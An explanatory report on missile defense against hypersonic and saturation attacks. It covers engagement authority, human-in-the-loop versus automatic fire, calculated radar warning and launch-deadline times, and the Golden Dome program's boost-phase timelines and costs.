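# Hypersonic and Saturation Missile Threats and the Automation of Missile Defense

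## How a missile is intercepted and who gives the order to fire

Missile defense means destroying an attacking missile in flight. The defender usually fires another missile, called an interceptor, which explodes beside the attacking missile or collides with it. Warships use interceptors to protect themselves, and armies use them to protect bases and cities in a theater of war. The United States also keeps a small force of interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against missiles from other continents. In January 2025 an executive order called for plans for a far wider defense of American territory against ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025). The program is now called Golden Dome.

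All of these defenses must work within a limited time. An engagement runs from the order to fire a defensive weapon at a particular target to the result. The engagement window opens with the first usable track of the missile and closes at the last moment an interceptor could launch and still stop it. Detection, tracking and identification take up part of the window, and the time left to decide whether to fire is called the decision time. Fast, maneuvering missiles shorten it, as do missiles that arrive in large groups. Some planners conclude that machines should make more of the decisions.

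### Four kinds of missile

A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes, then coasts like a thrown ball along a path set by gravity. Once radars have measured that path, computers can project it forward to the point of impact. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have ranges above 5,500 kilometers, spend most of the flight in space. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of scientists, puts the flight time for the 11,000 kilometers from North Korea to Boston at about 40 minutes.

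Cruise missiles stay in the atmosphere and can turn many times. Many fly slower than sound, so a long flight takes hours, but a low path and a weak radar echo can hide them until they are close.

A hypersonic glide vehicle rides up on a rocket, as a ballistic warhead does, and then glides and turns inside the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5, or roughly a mile a second). The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, or DIA (2025), says that it glides at altitudes of 15 to 50 kilometers for at least half of its flight. It is no faster than longer-range ballistic warheads, which also exceed Mach 5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but it can change course. American sensors would probably detect the launch, but nobody could then project the path or be sure of the target. The vehicle also flies low, so the curve of the Earth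 hides it from ground radars for longer. Most of these radars would detect a hypersonic weapon only late in its flight, the Congressional Research Service notes, which leaves minimal time to launch an interceptor.

Hypersonic cruise missiles use a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024) estimates their performance using a model based on the X-51A, an American test vehicle that flew at about Mach 5 and an altitude of about 20 kilometers in 2013. Above Mach 7 or 8, the jet-type fuel in these engines yields too little energy for useful thrust, so the missiles are slower than long-range gliders. In the model, they turn better than gliders do within the atmosphere, but not as well as supersonic cruise missiles. They are also slow enough for existing short-range defenses to hit. A weapon would have to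 start its final dive at Mach 9 or 10 to evade the newest interceptor of the Patriot, the US Army's mobile air defense system. These results extrapolate from one American design, and much less is public about Russian and Chinese missiles.

### The phases of flight

A ballistic missile passes through three phases, and each gives the defender a different target. In the first, the boost phase, the engines are still burning and the exhaust is bright. The warhead is still attached, so one hit destroys everything. The phase is short. The American Physical Society estimates that it lasts 289 seconds for North Korea's liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 and only about 170 for the solid-fueled Hwasong-18. As of early 2025, no system could intercept a missile in this phase. Golden Dome's planners want to build one with interceptors stationed in orbit.

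The midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes for an ICBM. The warhead coasts through space with the spent last stage, debris and perhaps decoys. The defender has more time here than in any other phase, but must work out which object is the warhead. This is difficult because a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead in a vacuum.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers. It lasts about 30 seconds, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), a seminar by the physicist who chaired the American Physical Society's study. Terminal interceptors must therefore be based very close to whatever they protect.

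In a glide vehicle's flight, a glide phase replaces most of the midcourse phase. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* explains that the vehicle flies below the altitudes at which midcourse defenses typically operate. Terminal defenses can reach it only near the end of its flight. The US Missile Defense Agency is developing a Glide Phase Interceptor to cover the gap between these defenses. Congress has told the Pentagon to have a first version working by the end of 2029, but the Congressional Research Service cites reports of a delay to 2035.

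### One engagement, step by step

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the American system against ICBMs, shows the whole sequence.

1. **Detect.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket exhaust and alert the radars.
2. **Track.** Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain follow the missile. A radar return is not yet a track: a computer or an operator must first evaluate it.
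3. **Identify.** In air defense generally, this means deciding whether an unknown object is friendly or hostile. Against an ICBM it also means picking out the warhead from the debris and decoys.
4. **Assign a weapon.** The fire-control system, meaning the sensors, computers and links that track a target, match a weapon to it and guide the shot, works out where an interceptor could meet the target. The American Physical Society expects the defense to fire four or five interceptors at each object that it cannot rule out.
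5. **Authorize.** Someone with the right to do so orders the shot.
6. **Launch.**
7. **Guide.** The interceptor's rocket releases a "kill vehicle," which steers itself into the target. Its infrared sensors first register the objects ahead about a minute before impact and can tell their shapes only in the last few seconds. Its own computer chooses which one to hit.
8. **Assess.** Sensors check whether the shot worked. If time remains, the defender can fire again, a practice known as shoot-look-shoot. For this system the American Physical Society calls it an untested aspiration.

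CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control*, a survey by a Washington think tank, stresses that sensors are needed throughout this cycle, from early warning to the final assessment. People are involved at fewer points. The commander of the Colorado brigade told Breaking Defense (2022) that crews of five soldiers in Colorado and Alaska operate the fire-control system and take direction from US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the American homeland.

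In air and missile defense generally, a person may confirm a track, correct an identification, choose a different weapon, give or refuse the order to fire, and decide on a second shot. After launch, an officer can still order "hold fire," which requires the crew to stop an interceptor already in flight if the equipment allows it. No person steers the interceptor during the last minute of a midcourse interception. A machine has long made the final choice among objects at that stage, but only after a person has ordered the engagement.

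### Who may give the order

Engagement authority is the right to order forces to fire on a particular target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) explains how it works under American doctrine. A new edition followed in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

The 2017 text distinguishes between identification, commit and engagement authority. Identification authority is the right to label a track friendly or hostile. Commit authority lets a unit prepare, for example by sending a fighter toward the target or tracking it with a missile battery. Neither includes permission to shoot, which requires engagement authority. Even when one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, firing is still a separate decision.

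Engagement authority in a theater of war starts with the joint force commander, who normally passes it to an area air defense commander. It can then be delegated to regional and sector commanders, a battalion, or a single battery. Delegation means giving the authority in advance to a lower commander, or to a machine acting under set rules. How far down it goes depends on the target. In an example from Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, only a sector commander or higher may authorize fire on aircraft, while individual batteries may fire on ballistic missiles, and the smallest short-range units may fire on cruise missiles and drones. Misidentifying an aircraft can kill a friendly crew or widen a war, whereas a ballistic missile leaves no time to ask for permission. As a general rule under the doctrine, a headquarters should keep the authority for as long as it can manage the battle adequately.

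Homeland defense against ballistic missiles works differently, because the authority to use the midcourse interceptors, called weapons release authority, originates with the President. Air University's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* reports that Northern Command has since set up Joint Task Force Gold to operate the future Golden Dome defenses.

Whoever holds the authority acts within rules of engagement, the standing orders on when, where and against what forces may use their weapons. Such rules may forbid a shot across a border, for instance, or at an aircraft beyond visual range. For missiles they are permissive: the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise that they should normally allow immediate engagement once sensors detect a cruise or ballistic missile. Commanders then tighten or loosen the rules from hour to hour through the weapons control status:

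- **Hold:** units fire only in self-defense or on a direct order.
- **Tight:** units fire only on targets that they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Free:** units may fire on anything that they have not positively identified as friendly.

Under "tight," a unit may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. A change to "free" lets it fire at any track not identified as friendly, including unknown ones.

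Doctrine also describes how closely a headquarters supervises its batteries. Under centralized control a battery must ask permission to fire at each target, while under decentralized control it fires on its own judgment within the rules and the headquarters watches, stepping in only when needed. "Autonomous" operation here refers to a crew, not a machine, that has lost all contact with headquarters and carries on under its last instructions.

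### In, on and out of the loop

A person and a machine can divide the decision to fire in three ways. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it fires and no person can stop that engagement in time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They argue that moving from approval to veto changes the kind of role the person has, though older scales of automation treat it as one more increment. If the operator hesitates or looks at the wrong screen for ten seconds, a system with a human on the loop fires anyway, while one with a human in the loop waits for approval.

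In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) say that human approval suits separate decisions with long intervals between them, while human supervision suits cases in which a person may not be able to decide fast enough. They reserve the out-of-the-loop position for systems that cannot communicate regularly with an operator. In missile defense, an operator in regular contact with the system can still be out of the loop if the engagement is too fast for them to intervene.

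"Weapons free" permits an officer to shoot but does not require it. The officer can notice that a track behaves oddly, call a neighboring unit, or wait. In automatic mode, by contrast, the fire-control system engages any target that meets preset conditions. The system does not tire or freeze, which is a real advantage, but a person made all the judgments earlier, when writing the conditions without knowing the case. Baum and Laux describe this as a different kind of control, in which the person asks whether the limits on all future decisions are tight enough rather than whether one decision was acceptable. They class it as a form of being on the loop. That stretches the term too far for missile defense, because if nobody can stop the shot, the human is out of the loop, even though a person wrote the rules.

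Much of an engagement can be automated while a human still decides whether to fire. Suppose a battery's computer forms the track, labels it hostile, picks the launcher and displays the firing solution, and an officer presses a button to fire. The human is in the loop. If the crew then changes one setting so that the computer fires unless the officer objects, the authorization changes, but tracking and weapon assignment work exactly as before.

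Automation in the earlier steps can still make an officer's approval largely a formality. An officer who has five seconds to decide on a target labeled "hostile" will mostly accept the label. Some systems can identify targets automatically, a function the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as having "no man in the loop." They note that it can reduce the workload and speed up identification when there are many targets, but that it can also lead to fire on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy by mistake.

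### Speed and numbers

Speed and numbers both push planners toward automation. Faster missiles leave less time for each decision, while larger salvos require more decisions at once, even when every missile is slow. Suppose an officer needs ten seconds to judge a track. The officer can handle a single fast missile that leaves twenty seconds to decide. If twelve slow cruise missiles arrive together and leave a minute to judge them all, the officer runs out of time, because judging twelve tracks takes two minutes.

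A salvo is a group of missiles fired to arrive close together. A saturation attack presents more simultaneous targets than the defense can track, decide on or shoot at. Stocks of missiles that could be used in such an attack are growing. DIA estimates that China has about 600 boosted hypersonic weapons, a class that includes glide vehicles, and will have 4,000 by 2035. It expects Russia to go from 200–300 to 1,000 over the same period. It also projects that each country will have 5,000 land-attack cruise missiles by then, up from about 1,000 in China and 300 to 600 in Russia. These are forecasts of total inventories, which a country can rarely launch all at once.

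Speed and saturation call for different remedies. Against speed, satellites that track a glider from above can open the engagement window earlier, and giving the battery authority to fire removes the need to call headquarters. The command network can also cause delay, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who doubt that the current American network could process data fast enough to stop a hypersonic weapon. Neither remedy reduces the number of judgments that a salvo requires. To manage that load, commanders can divide the tracks among more crews, approve a whole group at once, or accept weaker identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow weaker identification when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack together, although this raises the risk of hitting friendly forces.

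Automatic mode relieves both pressures, which explains its appeal, but it does not keep a defense from running out of interceptors. The midcourse system had 44 interceptors in early 2025. If it fired four or five at each suspicious object, it would run out after eight to eleven objects.

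## Calculated warning times for ships and theater defenses

Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying low over the sea until it is close. For a ship, this usually determines when the engagement window opens. Two formulas give rough values for the window's opening and close. By these formulas, a slow missile just above the waves can leave a crew less time than a hypersonic one high in the atmosphere.

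### When the radar can first detect the missile

The distance to the radar horizon is

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. Geometry alone would give a constant of 3.57. The larger number allows for the air, which bends radar beams slightly downward and carries them a little past the geometric horizon.

For a ship with its radar 15 meters above the water, a sea-skimming cruise missile flying at 5 meters crosses the horizon about 25 km away. At 0.3 km/s, just under the speed of sound, it hits the ship 84 seconds later. A supersonic sea-skimmer at 0.9 km/s appears at the same distance and hits in 28 seconds. A hypersonic glider at an altitude of 30 km crosses the horizon about 730 km away, so even at an average of 2.4 km/s (about Mach 8) it takes about 300 seconds to arrive, more than three times as long as the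 subsonic missile.

Boord and Hoffman point out in *Missile Defense Problem* that designers can have a missile fly low to keep it below the radar horizon for as long as possible. A taller mast helps the defender only a little: doubling the radar's height to 30 meters adds 22 seconds of warning against the subsonic missile and 7 against the supersonic one. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 meters has a horizon of about 400 km against the same sea-skimmers, which is 22 minutes of flight for the slower missile and more than 7 for the faster.

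For the glider, 300 seconds is an upper limit, because a radar may not detect an object as soon as it clears the horizon. Published warning times often leave out this delay. *Hypersonic Aircraft*, a DIACC article from a Dubai air-power conference, calculates that a Russian Zircon cruise missile at 20 km altitude could come into a radar's view at 582 km and pass overhead 3 minutes and 32 seconds later. This calculation uses the horizon formula with the radar at sea level and gives the best case for the defender. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, expect ground radars to detect gliders with ranges of up to a few thousand kilometers at about 400 km or more. Detection at 400 km would reduce the glider's warning time from 300 seconds to 167.

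A weak radar echo could shorten the warning time much further. The National Research Council's *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) models a hypothetical air defense radar that detects a target with a one-square-meter radar cross section at 160 nautical miles (296 km). Radar cross section measures the strength of the echo, and detection range varies with its fourth root. A missile with a hundredth of that cross section therefore comes within 94 km before the radar detects it, and at Mach 8 it arrives in less than 40 seconds. The committee concluded that a hypersonic missile's survival depended more on the size of its radar echo than on its speed, and it expected radars to be much better by the time anyone fielded such a missile. The radar cross sections of today's Chinese and Russian gliders are not public, so outsiders cannot say where between 40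 and 300 seconds the true warning time lies.

A ballistic missile of similar range gives more warning because it flies higher. Its peak altitude is about a quarter of its range, so a missile that flies 1,200 km, the reported range of China's DF-17 glider, climbs to roughly 300 km. It rises above the ship's horizon soon after launch, at a height of 70 or 80 km, and a rough calculation suggests that a strong enough radar could track it for about seven and a half minutes. The glider gives at most five minutes of warning, although it is no faster. In Wright and Tracy's model, a glider that starts its final dive at Mach 5 takes about 20 percent longer to cover 1,000 km than a maneuverable ballistic warhead on a somewhat flattened path.

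### The last moment to launch

Time to impact overstates what the crew has, because the interceptor also needs time to fly. Let D be the distance at which the radar detects the missile and R the shortest distance from the ship at which an interception is still acceptable. The missile flies at speed vₜ and the interceptor at vᵢ. The missile reaches distance R after (D − R)/vₜ seconds, and the interceptor must leave R/vᵢ seconds before that. The launch deadline, counted from detection, is therefore

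t = (D − R(1 + vₜ/vᵢ))/vₜ

The National Research Council used the same reasoning in its model, setting the two missiles' distances from the radar equal and solving for the point where they meet. The formula treats both speeds as constant and ignores altitude, but it is good enough to show which quantities matter.

Suppose the ship must stop a sea-skimmer at least 5 km away, with an interceptor that averages 1.2 km/s. That is Mach 4, about the speed Wright and Tracy give for the US Navy's SM-2 and SM-6. The ship must then launch within 63 seconds of detecting the subsonic missile, or 18 seconds for the supersonic one. The National Research Council allowed 8 seconds to establish a firm track, identify the target and launch. That would leave an officer about 55 seconds to think about the slower missile and 10 for the faster one.

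The calculation for a glider assumes a land-based interceptor that flies at 1.8 km/s, Wright and Tracy's estimate for the newest Patriot missile, and must meet the glider 30 km out. If the radar detects the glider at 400 km, the crew has 138 seconds to launch. With the National Research Council's radar and a target that returns a weak echo, the crew has 10 seconds.

Leaving time for a second shot uses up much of this warning time. In shoot-look-shoot, the first interception must happen farther out, so the first launch must come earlier. The last column below includes five seconds to judge whether the first shot succeeded.

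| Target | Detected at | Time to impact | Latest launch, one shot | Latest first launch, with time to look and fire again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimmer, 0.3 km/s | 25 km | 84 s | 63 s | 52 s |
| Sea-skimmer, 0.9 km/s | 25 km | 28 s | 18 s | 2 s |
| Glider, 2.4 km/s, detected at the horizon | 730 km | 304 s | 275 s | 224 s |
| Glider, 2.4 km/s, detected later | 400 km | 167 s | 138 s | 87 s |
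| Glider, 2.4 km/s, weak echo | 94 km | 39 s | 10 s | none |

Leaving time for a second shot at the subsonic missile uses 11 seconds of the warning time. For the supersonic missile it uses nearly all of the warning time, because the first interceptor would have to launch 2 seconds after detection. No crew can track, identify and decide that quickly, and with the 8-second allowance, even a fast system could not launch in time. The crew can instead fire two interceptors at once, which saves time but may waste one.

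The glider figures in the last column are too generous because they require a first interception 82 km away, and Patriot-type interceptors defend an area only a few tens of kilometers in radius. Other American interceptors cannot cover the difference. The Army's THAAD system cannot work below 40 km, where air friction would overheat its interceptor's infrared sensor, and Wright and Tracy calculate that gliders slower than about Mach 10 fly below that altitude. Midcourse interceptors, including the ship-launched SM-3, cannot engage anything below about 100 km. A crew may therefore track a glider for two minutes or more without a weapon that can reach it.

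Of the missiles in the table, the case for automatic fire is strongest against the supersonic sea-skimmer, because the curve of the Earth hides it until little time is left to respond. The case against gliders depends much more on radar performance.

### What maneuver adds

All these calculations are for a missile flying straight at the defender. Suppose instead that the glider accelerates sideways at 3 g, three times the acceleration of gravity, for 20 seconds. It moves sideways by half the acceleration times the square of the time, or about 6 km. It leaves the turn heading 14 degrees away from its original course and keeps moving away from its earlier path at nearly 0.6 km per second.

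A crew launches an interceptor toward a predicted intercept point, where the two missiles should meet if the target does not maneuver. A 3 g turn by the target can move that point by about 4 km during a 17-second interceptor flight, and a 3 g turn lasting 20 seconds can move it by more than 50 km during a 100-second flight. Long-range interceptors therefore need updated tracking data throughout their flight.

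The turn also leaves the defender unsure what the glider is aimed at. From 400 km out, a 14-degree change of course shifts the point of arrival by nearly 100 km to either side. Any ship or base along a front almost 200 km wide could be the target, and each crew must decide whether to fire interceptors at a missile that may be heading for someone else. The target becomes clearer as the glider approaches, but the crew has less time to respond. A crew that waits for the final dive to identify the target has waited too long, because a glider diving from 30 km at around 2 km/s can hit the ground in as little as 15 seconds, about the time the interceptor needs to fly out.

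Turning reduces a glider's speed and range, however. To turn, the glider must bank and drop into denser air, where drag is greater. By Wright and Tracy's equations, the 3 g turn would take it about 8 km lower and slow it by roughly a tenth. They also work through a gentler maneuver, in which a glider at Mach 10 drops 5 km, turns 30 degrees and then turns back to its original heading. This shifts its path only about 100 km to one side and shortens its total glide from 985 km to 565 km. An attacker can turn the glider once or twice to make its path harder to predict, but must launch from closer or use a bigger rocket.

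### How new is the threat?

Physicists have disputed some of the strongest claims about hypersonic weapons, which concern how little time they leave a defender. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. Drag slowed it continuously, and a glider that began at 6 km/s had lost half its speed after 6,000 km. Over intercontinental distances, it arrived later than a ballistic missile launched on a flattened path by the same rocket. In the model, American satellites could detect the vehicle's heat for most of the glide. Tracy and Wright call the weapons "evolutionary—not revolutionary" and think them unlikely to cut a defender's response time meaningfully.

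That conclusion applies better to a government that receives its warning from satellites than to a ship. Tracy and Wright measure time from launch, but a crew that depends on its own radar gets its first warning when the glider crosses the horizon, at the earliest. For that crew, the glider's low flight path removes several minutes of warning that a ballistic missile would have given.

Karako and Dahlgren (2022), in *Complex Air Defense*, argue that hypersonic weapons are novel in combining the speed and range of ballistic missiles with the low, maneuverable flight of cruise missiles. They say existing defenses can handle each set of traits separately, but the combination requires new sensors and interceptors. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which make such equipment, helped pay for the study. Tracy worked at the time for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The two sides disagree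 less than their headlines suggest. Karako told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon needs to prioritize hypersonic defense not offense*, 2022) that hypersonic missiles "are not unstoppable."

The sharper disagreement is about the last seconds of flight. Peters (2026), in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, an assessment from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, holds that maneuver at low altitude makes interception by THAAD and Patriot "difficult if not impossible." Wright and Tracy reach a different answer for Patriot, and they show the calculation. In the atmosphere both missiles steer with aerodynamic lift, and the sideways acceleration of each is

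a = C_L A ρ V²/(2m)

where C_L is its lift coefficient, A a reference area, ρ the density of the air, V the speed and m the mass. An interceptor needs two to three times the target's sideways acceleration to hit it reliably. Both fly through the same air when they meet, so density cancels out. Patriot's newest interceptor weighs about 160 kg once its fuel is gone, against 900 kg for the model glider, and this lightness roughly makes up for the factor of two to three. What remains is a simple rule: the interceptor must be about as fast as the target. At an estimated Mach 6, it should be able to stop a glider that has slowed to Mach 6 or less in its dive.

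A glider with 500 km to go at 2.4 km/s slows to about 1.5 km/s, or Mach 5, by the start of its dive, according to Wright and Tracy's simplified equations. It covers the 500 km in about 255 seconds, compared with 208 at constant speed. To stay above Mach 6 for most of the dive, a glider must begin the dive at around Mach 10. If it must first glide 1,000 km, it has to start the glide at Mach 13, which requires a much heavier rocket.

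Wright and Tracy's estimate has weak points. They inferred the interceptor's speed from its reported range, and they took the glider's lift figures from a wedge-shaped American design that may turn better than the cone-shaped gliders now in development. Their rule also assumes that the interceptor launches on time and toward the right place. Still, Peters offers no comparable calculation, and he concedes that hypersonic weapons have such tight performance margins that slight damage could bring them down. The SM-2 and SM-6 interceptors that ships carry fly at Mach 4, which may be too slow to stop the gliders that Patriot can stop.

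### Gaining time with satellites and distant radars

In the deadline formula, each extra 100 km of detection range adds 42 seconds against a glider at 2.4 km/s. If a satellite supplied a usable track when the glider was still 1,000 km away, the Patriot crew in the table would have 388 seconds to launch instead of 138. The interceptor would still meet the glider at the same place, so the crew could use all 250 extra seconds to decide.

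How much warning is usable depends largely on the quality of the information. Dahlgren (2023) distinguishes three levels in the CSIS study *Getting on Track*. Missile warning alerts the defender to a launch and gives a general direction. Missile tracking follows the weapon after its engines stop. Fire-control-quality tracking is precise and prompt enough to compute an interception. The United States has had satellite missile warning for decades but has relied mainly on surface radars for fire-control-quality tracking.

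Analysts disagree about how much existing satellites can do. Tracy and Wright estimate that a sensor similar to the current American system, SBIRS, could detect their glider until it slowed to about 1.6 km/s, and they consider it feasible to track the glider through most of its flight. Dahlgren holds that today's high-orbit warning satellites cannot supply detailed tracks after the boost phase. He cites a comparison of the glider's heat signature with "a slightly brighter candle in a sea of candles." Tracy and Wright took their sensor figures from a notional design in the open literature, so their result is stronger evidence that the glider emits enough heat to detect than that existing satellites can track it. By 2023, Wright and Tracy wrote that satellite data might be good enough to provide warning and point other sensors in the right direction, but not to guide an interceptor.

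New satellites in lower orbits are meant to close the gap, but many are needed. An infrared sensor measures direction but not distance, so two satellites must view the glider at the same time to fix its position in three dimensions. In Dahlgren's simulations, 91 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 km give constant two-satellite coverage of the globe if each can view a cone 120 degrees wide. With a cone of 110 degrees, the same 91 satellites leave gaps in coverage. But a wider view makes the glider harder to detect, because each pixel covers more ground and the glider's small hot spot fades into the background. The Missile Defense Agency's prototype, the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, uses a narrower view and swivels to follow its target.

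The data must also arrive quickly. Schneider, Ziarnick and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Dossier*, warn that a delay of even a few seconds between satellite, ground station and launcher can make the data useless for fire control. Calculation suggests a somewhat less severe problem. A glider at 2.4 km/s covers 12 km in five seconds, but a computer can project most of that motion forward. Although it cannot predict a turn, a 3 g turn begun during those five seconds moves the glider less than 400 meters off the projected path. An interceptor with a good seeker and room to steer can correct that error, while a cheaper one may miss. For this reason Dahlgren treats fire-control quality as relative to the interceptor, since poorer tracks require more capable interceptors.

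Distant radars can provide part of the same extra warning time. In a launch on remote, a ship fires on a track from another ship or sensor before its own radar has detected the target, then switches to its own radar later. In an engagement on remote, outside data guide the interceptor all the way. A radar ship 200 km ahead of the defended ship, along the glider's path, would add 83 seconds. A ship 20 km ahead would add 67 seconds against a subsonic sea-skimmer and 22 seconds against a supersonic one, more than doubling the time available to launch in both cases.

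Wright and Tracy conclude from this that the new satellites are not essential for protecting ships. They argue that faster interceptors would improve the defense more than new sensors would. They point to a Missile Defense Agency animation in which ships around an aircraft carrier detect the gliders and pass on the tracks, and an interceptor also succeeds after its own ship's radar has found the target. The animation illustrates a plan and is poor evidence of performance. Their argument also assumes that escorts are in the right place and that radars detect gliders at several hundred kilometers, which the National Research Council's small-echo case puts in doubt. Earlier detection adds minutes of decision time, while a faster interceptor can hit a faster target but adds little time. Doubling the Patriot missile's speed in the example above would move the launch deadline by only 8 seconds.

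A crew that fires on a track from a distant sensor has more time to decide, but it has no radar picture of its own to check the track against. It must trust that the sensor has followed the right object and that another unit has identified it correctly.

Ships can also lose the extra warning time that satellites provide. Dahlgren warns that jamming, a nuclear explosion in space or deliberately created debris could disable satellites across a band of low orbits, and he recommends spreading sensors over several orbits and adding aircraft. Aircraft would also help against sea-skimmers, which fly far slower than the speed at which the modeled glider fades from a satellite's view. If the satellites or the links fail during an attack, the ship can detect only what is above its own horizon, which leaves 18 seconds to launch against a supersonic sea-skimmer. A navy that relies on remote data to keep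 officers in the loop therefore still has to decide in advance who or what may fire when the data stop.

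## Calculated decision times for homeland defense and Golden Dome

A missile from another continent takes half an hour or more to reach most of the United States, and satellites detect its launch within the first minute. Officers defending the country therefore have far more warning than a ship's crew, which may have 18 seconds to launch an interceptor against a supersonic sea-skimming missile. The officers lose nearly all of that extra time if they try to hit an intercontinental missile while its engines are still burning, as Golden Dome's planners hope to do.

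### The Golden Dome program

President Trump signed the order founding Golden Dome on January 27, 2025, under the name "Iron Dome for America." The order covers attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries," which include Russia and China. In *The "Golden Dome": Midcourse Ballistic Missile Defense Technology and Broader Implications*, Grego (2026) calls this an important departure from earlier policy, which aimed to stop a small number of long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. The existing midcourse system still serves that purpose.

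In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), Karako describes Golden Dome as an initiative to connect existing defenses better and to develop new ones. Todd Harrison, who studies defense budgets at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, outlined its layers on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Golden Dome Missile Defense System, With Todd Harrison*. An "underlayer" protects particular places or regions from drones and cruise missiles. An upper layer of systems such as THAAD hits ballistic missiles in the terminal phase. The layer above that is in space, and its most disputed part is the space-based interceptor, a weapon kept in orbit to destroy missiles in flight, especially in the boost phase. American planners pursued the same idea in the 1980s under the Strategic Defense Initiative.

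Golden Dome's stated aim has narrowed since the order. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said that it prioritizes "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland," according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, mainly connects existing defenses, while the second, due in 2035, relies on new technology. On that schedule, boost-phase time limits will matter mainly after 2028.

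Nobody has yet flown one of the program's space-based interceptors. The Space Force is running a $3.2 billion prize competition to develop them, and 12 contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026. The competitors include Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, and flight demonstrations are due in 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). Production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office judges the interceptors feasible. Sensor work is further along. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). The program office has also tested command software that links sensors to weapons (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused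 on C2, software*).

Cost estimates range from $175 billion to as much as $6 trillion, partly because they cover different systems and periods. Trump promised a complete defense within three years for $175 billion, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Guetlein estimates $185 billion over 10 years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out the whole order. PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had refused to brief the office's analysts, and that the office called its design "one illustrative approach." More than 60 percent of the money would go to 7,800 space-based interceptors, able to engage 10 targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome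 Cost*. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites one American Enterprise Institute estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years. For a success rate close to 100 percent, the institute estimates that the space-based interceptors alone, as many as 85,400 of them, would cost up to $6 trillion.

As of November 2026, the Pentagon still planned a first working version of Golden Dome by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035. It had committed all of the nearly $25 billion that Congress provided in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Funding for 2027 was uncertain. The Pentagon had asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the regular one. Senators drafting the regular bill objected to that split and proposed putting an additional $9.4 billion in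 their bill instead.

### How long the boost phase leaves

Most modern ICBMs use solid-fuel boosters, which burn for about three minutes. Harrison divides those 180 seconds into three parts. Satellites and computers need about 30 seconds to detect the launch, form a track and establish that the missile is heading for the United States. People then need 15 to 30 seconds to decide. That leaves about 120 seconds for the interceptor to reach the missile.

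The 30 seconds Harrison allows for human decision-making assumes that the President has already delegated engagement authority to the unit's commander. In what he considers the best case, an operator calls over a supervisor, they check other data sources, and they decide quickly, with no time to call Washington.

The American Physical Society study, which Frederick Lamb chaired and Laura Grego co-chaired, allows less time. It assumes that modern sensors detect a solid-fuel missile 30 seconds after launch. Computers need another 15 seconds to work out where an interceptor could meet it, so even an automatic system could not usefully fire until about 45 seconds after launch. An earlier National Academies study found that committing an interceptor sooner would do more harm than good. Clouds can delay detection. Better sensors or machine learning might speed up the calculation, but nobody has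 yet quantified the gain.

At 45 seconds the defender knows roughly where the rocket is going but may not know what it is. It could be a shorter-range missile, a satellite launcher, a test, or a decoy launched to make the defender waste interceptors. According to Lamb's *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications* (2026), establishing that the rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory would usually take another 30 seconds or more.

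Harrison and the physicists both allow 30 seconds, but Harrison's 30 seconds are only for human judgment after the system has identified the missile. The physicists' "decision time" covers everything between the first estimate of the trajectory and the shot, including identification. If the computer needs all of that time to identify the missile, an officer has none left to judge the result. If the officer then takes Harrison's 30 seconds as well, the interceptor leaves 105 seconds after the missile's launch. In the American Physical Society's model it must hit by 165 seconds, so it has only 60 seconds to fly. The officer can save some time by following the identification as it develops, but must then decide with incomplete information.

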